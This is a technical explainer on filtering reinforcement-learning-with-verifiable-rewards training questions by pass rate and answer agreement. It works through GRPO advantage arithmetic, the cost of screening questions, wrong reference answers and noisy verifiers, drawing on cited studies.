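# Filtering reinforcement learning questions by model pass rate: removing questions that are too easy or have wrong answers

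## How models are trained on questions with known answers, and what the two filters do

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each question several times, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, science and programming, and most open reasoning models now depend on it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to a published training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

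RLVR needs a large set of questions with stored answers. Some questions in any such set are so easy that the model solves them every time, so it learns nothing from comparing its attempts. Others have a wrong stored answer, so training rewards a mistake. Developers look for both kinds by sampling many answers to each question from a model. They drop a question as too easy if the model always solves it, and they suspect the stored answer if the sampled answers agree with each other but not with it. These two filters should be judged by how much computation they save and whether they make the reward more correct. A filter may save a lot of computation but leave most of the wrong answers in place.

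### From a question to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one sampled attempt at a question, from the prompt to the final answer. Two rollouts on the same question usually differ because the policy generates text partly at random. A verifier, which may be a short program or another model, checks each rollout against the reference answer, which is a stored answer or, for code, a set of tests.

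The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a math example and a code example. The math problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The policy works through the addition and puts 77 in a box at the end. The verifier extracts the boxed number and gives a reward of 1 because it matches the reference answer. The code problem is to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The verifier runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 and gives a reward of 1 only if the outputs are 0, 1 and 55. Any other result gets a reward of 0, and the intermediate work doesn't affect the reward.

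Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, turns these rewards into a change in the policy. For each question the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, and each rollout gets a number called its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

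In a group of eight rollouts with three successes, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each success has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, about +1.29, and each failure has an advantage of −0.375/0.484, about −0.77. The update makes the policy more likely to produce the three correct rollouts and less likely to produce the five wrong ones.

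If all eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 1, so every r_i minus the mean is 0. If all eight fail, the mean is 0 and the differences are again 0. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so the version of the formula in Gupta and Joshi has a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the eight rollouts, because a group contributes to the gradient only if its rewards are not all equal. This is also true of variants of GRPO. *Magistral* (2025), the AI company Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, subtracts the group mean and leaves the rescaling to a later step, but the subtraction still produces the zeros.

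However, many developers also reward things other than correctness, such as the format or length of a response, so eight correct rollouts can still earn different rewards. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Indian entrance examinations. They kept a few questions the model always solved for a short opening phase that taught the answer format, and left them out of the longer phases that followed.

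### The pass-rate filter

A model's pass rate on a question is the share of its rollouts that the verifier accepts. To measure it, a developer samples k rollouts from a reference model, often the policy before training, and counts the number c that match the reference answer. The measured pass rate is c/k. The question is always solved if c equals k, never solved if c is 0, and sometimes solved otherwise. A pass-rate filter keeps or drops questions based on this rate. The mildest version drops only always-solved questions. Many developers also drop never-solved questions, and some keep a narrower range. Lambert describes a common rule that keeps questions with a pass rate of 20 to 80%.

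Whether a question counts as "always solved" depends on the model and on k, the number of rollouts per question, and developers choose very different values of k. Rastogi and colleagues sampled four rollouts per question and *Magistral* sampled sixteen, while *Big-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematics problems, reports pass rates from 64. A question that the model solves nine times in ten on average will be solved in every rollout 66% of the time with four rollouts, 43% with eight, 19% with sixteen and about 0.1% with 64.

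A developer who wants to remove only the questions that a model always or never solves does not always need to sample all k answers. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) points out that one success is enough to show that the model can solve a question. Similarly, one failure shows that the model does not always solve it, so the developer can stop sampling once a question has produced one of each.

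Offline filtering happens once, before training, so its results can become outdated as the policy improves. A question the policy sometimes solved at the start may be one it always solves a few hundred steps later. Online filtering happens during training and uses the policy's own rollouts. *Magistral*, for example, discards every group with zero advantage when it assembles a batch. These rollouts reflect the current policy, but the developer must use compute to generate them before knowing which to discard.

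The offline filter avoids those wasted rollouts but requires k rollouts per question before training. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often training returns to each question. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained on 512 software tasks for 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. That comes to 20 rollouts per task over the whole run. On this schedule, measuring every task with eight rollouts would reduce the total number of rollouts only if the filter dropped more than two tasks in five. Lambert describes runs that go over the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, in which case the rollouts used for measuring are a negligible share of the total.

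### The agreement filter

An agreement filter can use the same rollouts, but it needs the wrong answers as well as the right ones. The developer extracts the final answer from each rollout, groups equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5, and finds the most common one. If enough rollouts share that answer, the developer compares it with the reference answer. If the two match, the filter changes nothing. If they differ, the developer can flag the question for a person to check, drop it, or overwrite the reference answer.

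*Magistral* describes using both filters in sequence on mathematics questions. Mistral first trained a model by reinforcement learning solely to grade the questions, reasoning that a weaker model would have discarded difficult ones as unsolvable. This model attempted every question sixteen times. Mistral removed the questions it solved most easily and those it never solved, then removed those where a majority of the attempts agreed on a final answer that contradicted the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong and all sixteen attempts agree on a different one, the first filter has already removed the question as never solved. The second filter can therefore remove only questions where at least one attempt matched the suspect reference answer.

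Two correct programs rarely look alike, so for code Mistral compared outputs instead. It ran many solutions on each test and discarded tests on which the outputs did not agree enough. Where the outputs agreed but no solution passed, it assumed that the test was wrong and replaced the expected output with the most common one.

The votes can also come from several models, and the threshold can be stricter than a majority. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applies such a rule to three models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions. The rule flagged 134 questions (8.9%) where every readable answer was the same option, which differed from the reference answer. Looser thresholds raised the flagged share to 23.9%.

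Rastogi and colleagues kept a question only if at least one sampled solution matched its reference answer. They sampled one solution per question, then four for each question still unconfirmed, then sixteen for each that remained. The three rounds confirmed roughly 80%, 8% and 4% of the questions, and the rest were removed. This rule does not depend on whether the answers that contradict the reference agree with each other, so it removes correct questions that are too hard for the model along with mislabelled ones. It also keeps a question with a wrong reference answer if any sampled solution happens to make the same mistake.

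### Three questions through both filters

The table shows how two filters treat three questions, using invented rollouts. The pass-rate filter drops only questions the model always solves, and the agreement filter requires a majority of the eight rollouts to agree.

| Question | Reference answer | Final answers of eight rollouts | Pass rate | Pass-rate filter | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
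| Sum of the primes below 20 | 77 | 77 eight times | 8/8 | Drops it | No flag |
| Ways to tile a 4 × 6 board with dominoes | 281 | 281 twice, six different wrong numbers | 2/8 | Keeps it | No flag |
| Sum of the primes below 30 | 100 (correct: 129) | 129 seven times, 100 once | 1/8 | Keeps it | Flags it |

In the last row, the answer key mistakenly leaves out the prime 29, and one of the eight rollouts makes the same mistake. Judged by its pass rate, the question looks hard and useful. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the rollout that left out 29 gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven correct rollouts gets −0.38. Training on this group teaches the policy to leave out 29. If no rollout had made the mistake, the pass rate would have been 0 and the group would not have changed the policy. A filter that also drops questions with a pass rate of 0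 would then have removed this one without anyone learning that its key was wrong.

The agreement filter could easily have flagged the tiling question by mistake. If five of the six failures had made the same counting error and returned 271, the filter would have found a majority against the reference answer, which is correct. Nobody could tell that case from the mislabelled one from the counts alone. For that reason, *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) treats even unanimous disagreement with a reference answer as grounds for review and not as evidence of an error.

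### Where wrong reference answers come from

Many reference answers come from websites or old question banks that nobody checked for this purpose. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems, took some of its answers from posts on a community wiki. It used posts with a hidden "solution" tag or a boxed expression, on the assumption that these were more likely to be right, and had GPT-4 reformat them. Rastogi and colleagues used question banks from PhysicsWallah, an Indian teaching company, and found that some of the answer keys were incorrect or inconsistent.

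Human annotators make mistakes even when they write answers specifically for a dataset. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) corrected 372 of the 600 training examples they took from BIRD, a dataset that pairs English questions with database queries.

A reference answer can also be right but incomplete, because the question has several valid answers and the key records only one. Zhu and Kang rechecked a set of mathematics answers that earlier researchers had collected as wrong, and found that the key was missing a valid answer in 9.0% of cases.

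In programming, the most common problem is a test that requires something the task description doesn't mention. Bug-fixing tasks pair a description of a bug, called the issue, with the tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Zhang and colleagues note that the people who build collections of these tasks check only that the tests pass with the original fix and fail without it, so other correct fixes may still fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in an evaluation set whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. In 35.5% of them, the tests required particular implementation details, and in a further 18.8%, they checked for functions that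 the description did not mention.

Tests can be too weak as well as too strict. Zhang and colleagues describe a patch to a function in the pandas data library that passed every test even though it ignored one of the function's options. Rewarding a wrong response like this one is called a false positive, and giving no reward to a correct response is called a false negative.

A verifier can produce false negatives even when the reference answer is correct. If the reference answer is 1/2 and the rollout ends in 0.5, a verifier that compares the two as text will reject a correct response. Such mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A false negative of this kind has the same effect on a single group of rollouts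 as a wrong reference answer, and a careless agreement filter will confuse the two, because eight rollouts that all end in 0.5 appear to agree that 1/2 is wrong. An engineer can fix the comparison for every question at once, but somebody has to find and correct wrong reference answers one by one. Zhu and Kang therefore consider annotation errors the more persistent problem.

### Majority and consensus filters before language models

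Checking stored answers against the votes of several models is much older than RLVR. Brodley and Friedl (2011), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, applied the idea to ordinary classification, such as deciding from satellite measurements whether a patch of land is forest or grassland. They split the training data into four parts, trained three different learning algorithms on three of the parts, and used the resulting classifiers to predict the labels in the fourth. They repeated this until every example had three predictions. Their majority filter removes an example if more than half of the classifiers contradict its label, while their consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

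The majority filter keeps fewer mislabeled examples than the consensus filter but removes more correctly labeled ones. If three classifiers err independently, each with a 20% chance of contradicting a correct label and a 20% chance of reproducing a wrong one, the majority filter removes 10.4% of the correctly labeled examples and keeps 10.4% of the mislabeled ones. The consensus filter removes only 0.8% of the correctly labeled examples but keeps 48.8% of the mislabeled ones. Brodley and Friedl assume independent errors for this calculation, which is a strong assumption for language models.

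In Brodley and Friedl's experiments, both filters improved accuracy when the labels contained errors. On the satellite data, with about 14% of the labels deliberately corrupted, a decision tree reached 75.9% accuracy without filtering, 83.5% after the majority filter and 82.8% after the consensus filter. With no added errors, filtering brought no gain. They also warned that a correctly labelled exception to a general rule looks like a mislabelled example. In RLVR, a correctly labelled hard question likewise looks mislabelled if it has a common wrong answer. They recommended the consensus filter where data are scarce and the majority filter where they are plentiful. Losing good questions to a majority vote would matter less for Mistral, which started from about 700,000 mathematics questions, than for a developer with a few hundred software tasks.

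## What mathematics predicts about easy and never-solved questions

With elementary probability, one can calculate much of what a pass-rate filter can save and how often a filter based on a few rollouts will misjudge a question. Both calculations start from the question's true pass rate, p, the share of rollouts that would succeed if the model attempted the question endlessly.

### How often a group carries gradient

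Each rollout receives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average reward is p, and the average squared reward is also p, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1.

If the rollouts are independent, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The group therefore carries gradient with probability

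1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| True pass rate | Reward variance | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

With groups of eight rollouts, a question with a pass rate of 0.99 changes the policy about once in thirteen visits. Doubling the group size nearly doubles that chance but also doubles the number of rollouts, so it gains nothing per rollout. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the expected number of rollouts needed to get at least one success and one failure is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, where p is the pass rate. That is 3 rollouts at p = 0.5, about 10 at 0.9 and about 100 at 0.99.

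When an easy question produces a mixed group, the update is fairly large. With c successes in a group of G, the absolute values of the GRPO advantages add up to 2√(c(G − c)), which is 8 for four successes in eight and 5.3 for seven in eight. Easy questions contribute little to training mainly because few of their groups are mixed. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that for several related algorithms, noise also far outweighs the signal in the gradient when the pass rate is near 0 or 100%.

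The share of groups with no gradient depends on how many questions the model almost always or almost never solves. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sampled eight rollouts from the small open model Qwen3-1.7B on each of 37,970 competition-style mathematics questions. The model never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%. During training on randomly drawn questions, the share of groups with no gradient was 62% with four rollouts per question, 48% with eight, 37% with sixteen and 31% with 32. The share falls slowly because most of these groups come from questions the model almost always or almost never solves.

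On this set, filtering out only the easy questions can help modestly. If later groups had the same results as the first ones, dropping the always-solved 17.1% would raise the share of groups that carry gradient from about 49% to about 59%. Most of the groups without gradient come from never-solved questions. Koyluoglu also estimates that, on the same questions with pass rates from the larger Qwen3-4B, even perfect selection by pass rate would multiply the average size of the advantages by at most 2.15.

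### From reward variance to the distance left to travel

The gradient formula explains why questions with extreme pass rates are useless, but its value changes little between 0.3 and 0.7, so it gives little reason to prefer 0.5. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to prefer 0.5. It starts from a common form of the training objective, which maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

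For this objective the optimal policy has a known form. It takes the initial probability of each response, multiplies it by e^(1/β) if the response is correct, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling divides everything by Z = 1 − p + p·e^(1/β), where p is the initial policy's pass rate. For a correct response, the logarithm of initial over optimal probability is log Z − 1/β, and for a wrong one it is log Z. Averaging over the initial policy's responses gives the divergence between the two policies:

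D = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

If p is 0 or 1, D is zero and the initial policy is already optimal. For p between 0 and 1, the leading term of D expanded in powers of 1/β is p(1 − p)/(2β²). Bae and colleagues present this term as a lower bound on D for every positive β and conclude that the model learns most from questions with p near 0.5, which agrees with their training results.

However, they assume in their proof that 1/β is much smaller than 1 and drop terms of order 1/β³ and higher. Without that assumption, the bound can fail. The table compares the variance formula with the exact divergence.

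| Initial pass rate | Formula, β = 1 | Exact, β = 1 | Formula, β = 0.1 | Exact, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A large β penalizes change heavily, and developers usually choose a β far below 1. With β at 0.1, the divergence is largest near p = 0.1, and the model has more left to learn even from a question at 0.01 than from one at 0.5. This strengthens the argument for dropping easy questions, but the argument for treating hard and easy questions alike no longer holds.

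Li and colleagues find a similar asymmetry in a different way. They approximate the rise in a question's pass rate after one update as p(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 1/3. The estimated rise is nine times as large for a question at 0.1 as for one at 0.9, though groups from the two are equally likely to produce a gradient. Intuitively, the question at 0.9 has less room to improve, because its pass rate can rise by at most 0.1.

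Both arguments are idealised. The divergence measures how far the optimum is from the starting point, not how quickly training reaches it. A question with a pass rate of 0.01 may start far from the optimum and still produce almost no groups with both correct and wrong answers. Both arguments also treat each question separately, but developers hope that practice on one question will help with others.

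### What "always solved" means after eight or sixteen rollouts

A model can solve a question in every sampled rollout even when its true pass rate on that question is below 1. This happens often in small samples when the pass rate is 0.9. At a pass rate of only 0.69, the model still solves the question in eight of eight rollouts about one time in twenty. The pass rate that gives the same one-in-twenty chance is 0.83 for sixteen rollouts and about 0.95 for 64.

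The share of always-solved questions that the model can still fail depends on the mix of questions. Koyluoglu fitted a smooth distribution of true pass rates to the Qwen3-4B results. Under that fit, the model would solve 27.4% of questions eight times out of eight and 22.2% sixteen times out of sixteen. So of the questions it solves eight times in a row, it would solve 81% (22.2/27.4) on all of the next eight attempts too. It would fail the other 19% at least once, and those questions would produce a gradient.

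The pass-rate filter therefore removes some good questions, but this is a minor fault. Eight rollouts are better used on a question with a 99% chance of producing a gradient than on one with a 19% chance. The loss is greater if the question set is small and the developer has no better questions to replace those removed.

Sampling error also misplaces questions when the bands are narrower. When Koyluoglu measured 500 questions again with sixteen rollouts, 34% of them moved to a different one of nine difficulty levels. The average for each level hardly changed, so the noise had little effect on a method that chooses among levels. But when a rule permanently drops individual questions, these errors don't average out. With eight rollouts, a question with a true pass rate of 90% has a 19% chance of landing inside the 20 to 80% band that many developers keep.

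### What "never solved" means

The same arithmetic applies at the other end. A question with p = 0.05 fails sixteen times in sixteen 44% of the time, and one with p = 0.01 does so 85% of the time. Yet with groups of eight, the question at 0.05 would carry gradient on about a third of its visits. Under Koyluoglu's fit, about a fifth of the questions that the model fails eight times running would yield a success in the next eight rollouts. (The fit assumes that no question has a true pass rate of exactly zero, which a wrong reference answer can easily produce.)

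*Hard or Just Unreached?* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues, 2026) looks for solvable questions among those that models fail in every sampled attempt. The researchers gave four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions). Each model attempted each question six times with ordinary random sampling. The models failed all six attempts on 5.1% to 43.5% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

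They then ran each model six more times with random sampling switched off. One run used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In the other five, they replaced one internal vector, partway through the network at the last token of the prompt, with arbitrary values such as zeros or random numbers. Together, the six runs solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the missed questions on the two mathematics benchmarks, and up to 28.9% on MMLU-Pro. Greedy decoding alone solved at most 8.9%. For example, Qwen-2.5-3B failed six times to count the ways of arranging ten coloured plates around a circular table with the two green ones apart, but greedy decoding then gave the right answer, 588.

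These figures don't measure the share of questions that a never-solved filter removes by mistake. The policy in RLVR learns from its own ordinary rollouts, and Zhou and colleagues stress that a model with an overwritten vector is a different system. They also don't report a second batch of six ordinary samples on the missed questions. The nearest comparison kept the total number of runs fixed and replaced one ordinary sample with one edited run. This got correct answers on only 1.66 more questions per 1,000 on average, and it helped in eight of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten answer options, several different guesses will also include the right letter fairly often by luck.

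Ordinary sampling error could explain much of the recovery. Koyluoglu's fit predicts that eight more plain rollouts would recover a similar share, a fifth of failed questions, though the fit comes from a different model and question set. Either way, six or eight failures are weak evidence that a model cannot solve a question.

A developer who wants to keep such questions can generate many more rollouts for each one. Li and colleagues calculate that a question at p = 0.01 needs about 229 rollouts for a 90% chance of a mixed group, and they propose moving rollouts from easy questions to hard ones within a fixed total. The developer can also raise the pass rate first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes using large samples to find questions at the edge of a model's ability, then adding a teacher's guidance on a few of them until mixed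 groups appear.

### When the pass rate belongs to another model

So far p has been the pass rate of the policy itself. If the reference model is a different model, extra rollouts give a more precise estimate of that model's pass rate, not the policy's. A stronger reference model will solve some questions every time that the policy solves only half the time, so the filter drops the questions with the most gradient. With a weaker reference model, the filter keeps questions that the policy has already mastered.

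The mismatch can be large. The questions in Koyluoglu's experiments have difficulty labels from a stronger model. These labels correlate reasonably well with the 1.7B model's own pass rates (−0.64, negative because the labels measure difficulty), but they identify only about a third of the questions that produce no gradient for that model. The share of questions that were always or never solved in eight rollouts also differed within one model family. It was 51% for the 1.7B model and 62% for the 0.6B model, and never-solved questions made up the whole increase.

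The policy also changes during training, so the pass rates a developer measured beforehand can become outdated. Li and colleagues tracked a 7B mathematics model for 1,000 steps, about fourteen passes over its questions. Early in the first pass, nearly 95% of groups were all wrong. By the end, about 40% were all right and about 20% were all wrong. A developer who dropped every never-solved question at the early peak in all-wrong groups would have removed almost the entire set, including most of the questions the model later learned to solve.

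Koyluoglu's 1.7B model changed much less. The share of groups without gradient stayed at about half over 1,000 steps. But that run used only 64,000 rollouts, compared with about two million in the run by Li and colleagues, so the policy had far less opportunity to improve past its measured pass rates.

An outdated pass rate causes different errors for easy and never-solved questions. A question the policy always solves will usually stay easy as the policy improves, so dropping it remains correct, but the filter also keeps other questions that have since become easy. Among the never-solved questions, it wrongly excludes some that the policy can now sometimes solve. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the questions went from producing no gradient to producing some during training.

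Sampling error and drift together explain why an offline filter never removes all the waste. After Koyluoglu dropped every question that the untrained model solved in none or all of eight attempts, 18% of the training groups still carried no gradient, compared with 46% without the filter. Using an outside model instead of the policy to estimate pass rates doesn't avoid the drift. When Bae and colleagues had a larger outside model attempt the questions from their training batches, it solved them more often than the policy did before training but less often than the policy did afterwards.

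### When screening pays for itself

Measuring every question's pass rate before training takes k rollouts per question. If the filter drops a share d of the questions, each later pass over the set saves G rollouts for every dropped question. The rollouts saved equal the rollouts used for measuring after k/(dG) passes.

Screening 100,000 questions with sixteen rollouts each takes 1.6 million rollouts. If the filter drops 40% of the questions and training uses groups of sixteen, each training pass saves 40,000 × 16, or 640,000 rollouts. The filter therefore breaks even at 2.5 passes. With only one pass, the developer uses 960,000 more rollouts than with no filter. Three passes save 1.92 million rollouts, a net gain of 320,000.

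A filter that drops fewer questions takes more training to save as many rollouts as screening used. In Koyluoglu's set, with eight rollouts for screening and eight for training, dropping both the always-solved and never-solved questions reaches that point after about 1.9 passes, while dropping only the always-solved questions takes about 5.8. His runs were far too short for either. Screening took 303,760 rollouts, and each main training run used between 4,000 and 32,000. Even if the filter had removed every group without gradient, it would have needed about twenty of the longest runs to save as many rollouts as screening used.

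The result changes if screening takes less compute or serves a second purpose. The table still assumes 100,000 questions, groups of sixteen and a filter that drops 40% of the questions.

| How the developer screens | Cost, in full-price rollouts | Passes to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Sixteen rollouts per question | 1.6 million | 2.5 |
| Sixteen rollouts from a model that costs a quarter as much | 0.4 million | 0.6 |
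| Up to sixteen, stopping after one success and one failure | about 0.97 million | 1.5 |
| Sixteen rollouts, with two training runs sharing the results | 1.6 million | 1.25 per run |
| The first training pass doubles as the screen | none extra | 1 |

Filtering with a model that needs less compute gives that model's pass rates, not those of the model being trained, though it appears to save the most compute. Using fewer rollouts also saves compute but removes more good questions.

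The early-stopping figure comes from applying the rule to Koyluoglu's fitted distribution, which gives an average of 9.7 rollouts per question. The saving is limited because the questions the filter will drop use all sixteen rollouts. A developer who wants to remove only always-solved questions can stop at the first failure, which takes about 5.5 rollouts on average. On that distribution, this lowers the break-even point for the easy-question filter from 4.5 passes to 1.6. However, sampling on a mislabelled question would often stop after a single contradicting answer, and an agreement filter needs several.

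Using the first training pass as the screen adds no rollouts and starts saving them in the second pass. Over three passes it saves 1.28 million rollouts, four times the net saving from screening separately. Li and colleagues also take their pass rates from the previous pass. These rates come from the policy itself, but each is a full pass old when the developer uses it.

Some developers predict the pass rate instead of generating rollouts to screen questions. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small text model alongside the policy to estimate from a question's wording whether its rollouts would all earn the same reward. After 100 steps of practice, the small model began rejecting questions before the policy generated any rollouts for them, and it eventually rejected about half. A training step took 126 seconds, compared with 122 for plain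 GRPO and 212 for an online filter that generates groups first and discards the useless ones. The 212 seconds is roughly what the gradient formula predicts, since filling a batch takes twice as many groups if half of them carry no gradient. Koyluoglu measured a factor of 2.14 for the same kind of filter.

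## What mathematics predicts about wrong answers and about agreement between models

The calculations so far assumed that a rollout matching the reference answer is correct. If the reference answer is wrong, the measured pass rate is the share of rollouts that give that wrong answer, so a question that the model solves easily can look hard.

### When a wrong reference answer does harm

Ordinary supervised training moves the model towards every wrong label, but in RLVR the policy learns only from answers it produces itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a wrong reference answer active if the policy sometimes produces it and inactive if it never does. When the wrong answer is inactive, every rollout fails, so the group gives no gradient and the rollouts are wasted. Active wrong answers do harm because training rewards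 the rollouts that make the mistake and lowers the probability of the correct ones.

Formally, the line is at a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives almost any short answer some tiny probability, so the practical question is how often the wrong answer turns up. If a policy gives it in 1% of rollouts, about 8% of groups of eight rollouts will contain it. At 10%, 57% will. Even a common mistake doesn't appear in every group. Yang and colleagues calculate that if a policy makes the mistake half the time on each of 400 questions, eight rollouts per question have only a 21% chance of including it on all 400.

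A pass-rate filter mostly removes inactive wrong answers, which are the harmless kind. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 questions have wrong reference answers, 300 of them inactive and 200 active. A filter that drops never-solved and always-solved questions removes the 300 inactive ones and perhaps 3,800 of the 9,500 good questions. The share of wrong reference answers falls from 5% to 3.4%, but nearly all the active ones remain. A filter that drops only always-solved questions raises the share, because almost every question it drops has a correct reference answer. If it drops 1,600 good questions and keeps all 500 with wrong answers, the share rises from 5% to 6%.

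Keeping only questions with pass rates of 20 to 80% also removes active wrong answers that the policy rarely gives. The active wrong answers that remain are mistakes the policy makes often.

The harm on a mislabelled question also depends on the rest of the set, since practice on good questions can teach the policy to solve the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for early training. On mislabelled questions, the correct answer gains on the wrong one as long as the mislabelled share of the set is below

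γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and γ measures how strongly learning carries over from one question to another. If the two averages are equal, the threshold is 33% for γ = 0.5 and 9% for γ = 0.1. The proof assumes that the policy starts out preferring the correct answer to the wrong reference answer, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the policy already favours. (Yang and colleagues use the early gain to replace suspect reference answers during training.)

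### Random errors weaken the learning signal

The simplest model of a faulty reward assumes random errors. The verifier rejects a correct response with probability FN, the false-negative rate, and accepts a wrong one with probability FP, the false-positive rate, whatever the question. If a share p of the policy's responses is truly correct, the average reward is

p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + Jp, where J = 1 − FP − FN

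GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. On average, this leaves a correct response with (1 − FN) − (FP + Jp) = J(1 − p) and a wrong response with FP − (FP + Jp) = −Jp. With a perfect verifier the two values would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones has a J of 0.7. Gupta and Joshi point out that this factor is exact only for algorithms that just subtract the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which introduces another factor.

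Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about whole training runs. In their simplest case the policy chooses between one correct and one wrong way of answering a question, and the pass rate p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. J/σ is the gap between the average advantage of correct and wrong responses. One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the policy has to sample both kinds of response to compare them. The other is there because a change in the policy's internal scores barely moves a probability that is already near 0 or 1.

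Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the pass rate rises or falls. If J is positive, the pass rate rises towards 1, but more slowly when J is smaller. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1. If J is zero, the pass rate drifts without direction, and if J is negative, it falls towards 0.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems, with eight rollouts per problem. They ran each program against its tests and randomly flipped some of the verdicts, separately for each rollout. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

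| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction was as predicted in every row. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one. In theory, they would catch up only without a KL penalty, and this experiment used none. With a penalty, training settles at a balance point that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

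At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula explains this through σ, which at a pass rate of 12.8% is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. Learning should therefore be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. When most responses are wrong, false positives reward many of them, so the few correct responses hardly stand out. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their formulas for the end of training, but those formulas favour the run with only false positives, which did worse.

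### Errors tied to particular questions

In that experiment, every rollout had its own chance of a wrong verdict, whereas a wrong reference answer affects every rollout on its question in the same way. J is 1 on questions with correct reference answers. On a mislabelled question, the verifier rejects every correct response, so FN is 1 and J equals −FP, where FP is the share of wrong responses that match the reference answer. Averaging over the set hides this difference. If 5% of reference answers are wrong, the average J is about 0.95 or slightly less, which suggests that training will be only about 5% slower, even though no single question has a J of 0.95.

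J is therefore zero for an inactive wrong answer and negative for an active one. In the earlier example about primes below 30, the only wrong rollout matched the faulty key, so J was −1. Training pushes the policy in the wrong direction on that question, however good the average is. Larger groups don't help, because they make it more likely that some rollout makes the mistake and is rewarded for it.

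Ordinary verifier errors also cluster by question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight rollouts on mathematics questions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, n votes with correlation r carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Eight rollouts with r = 0.53 therefore carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

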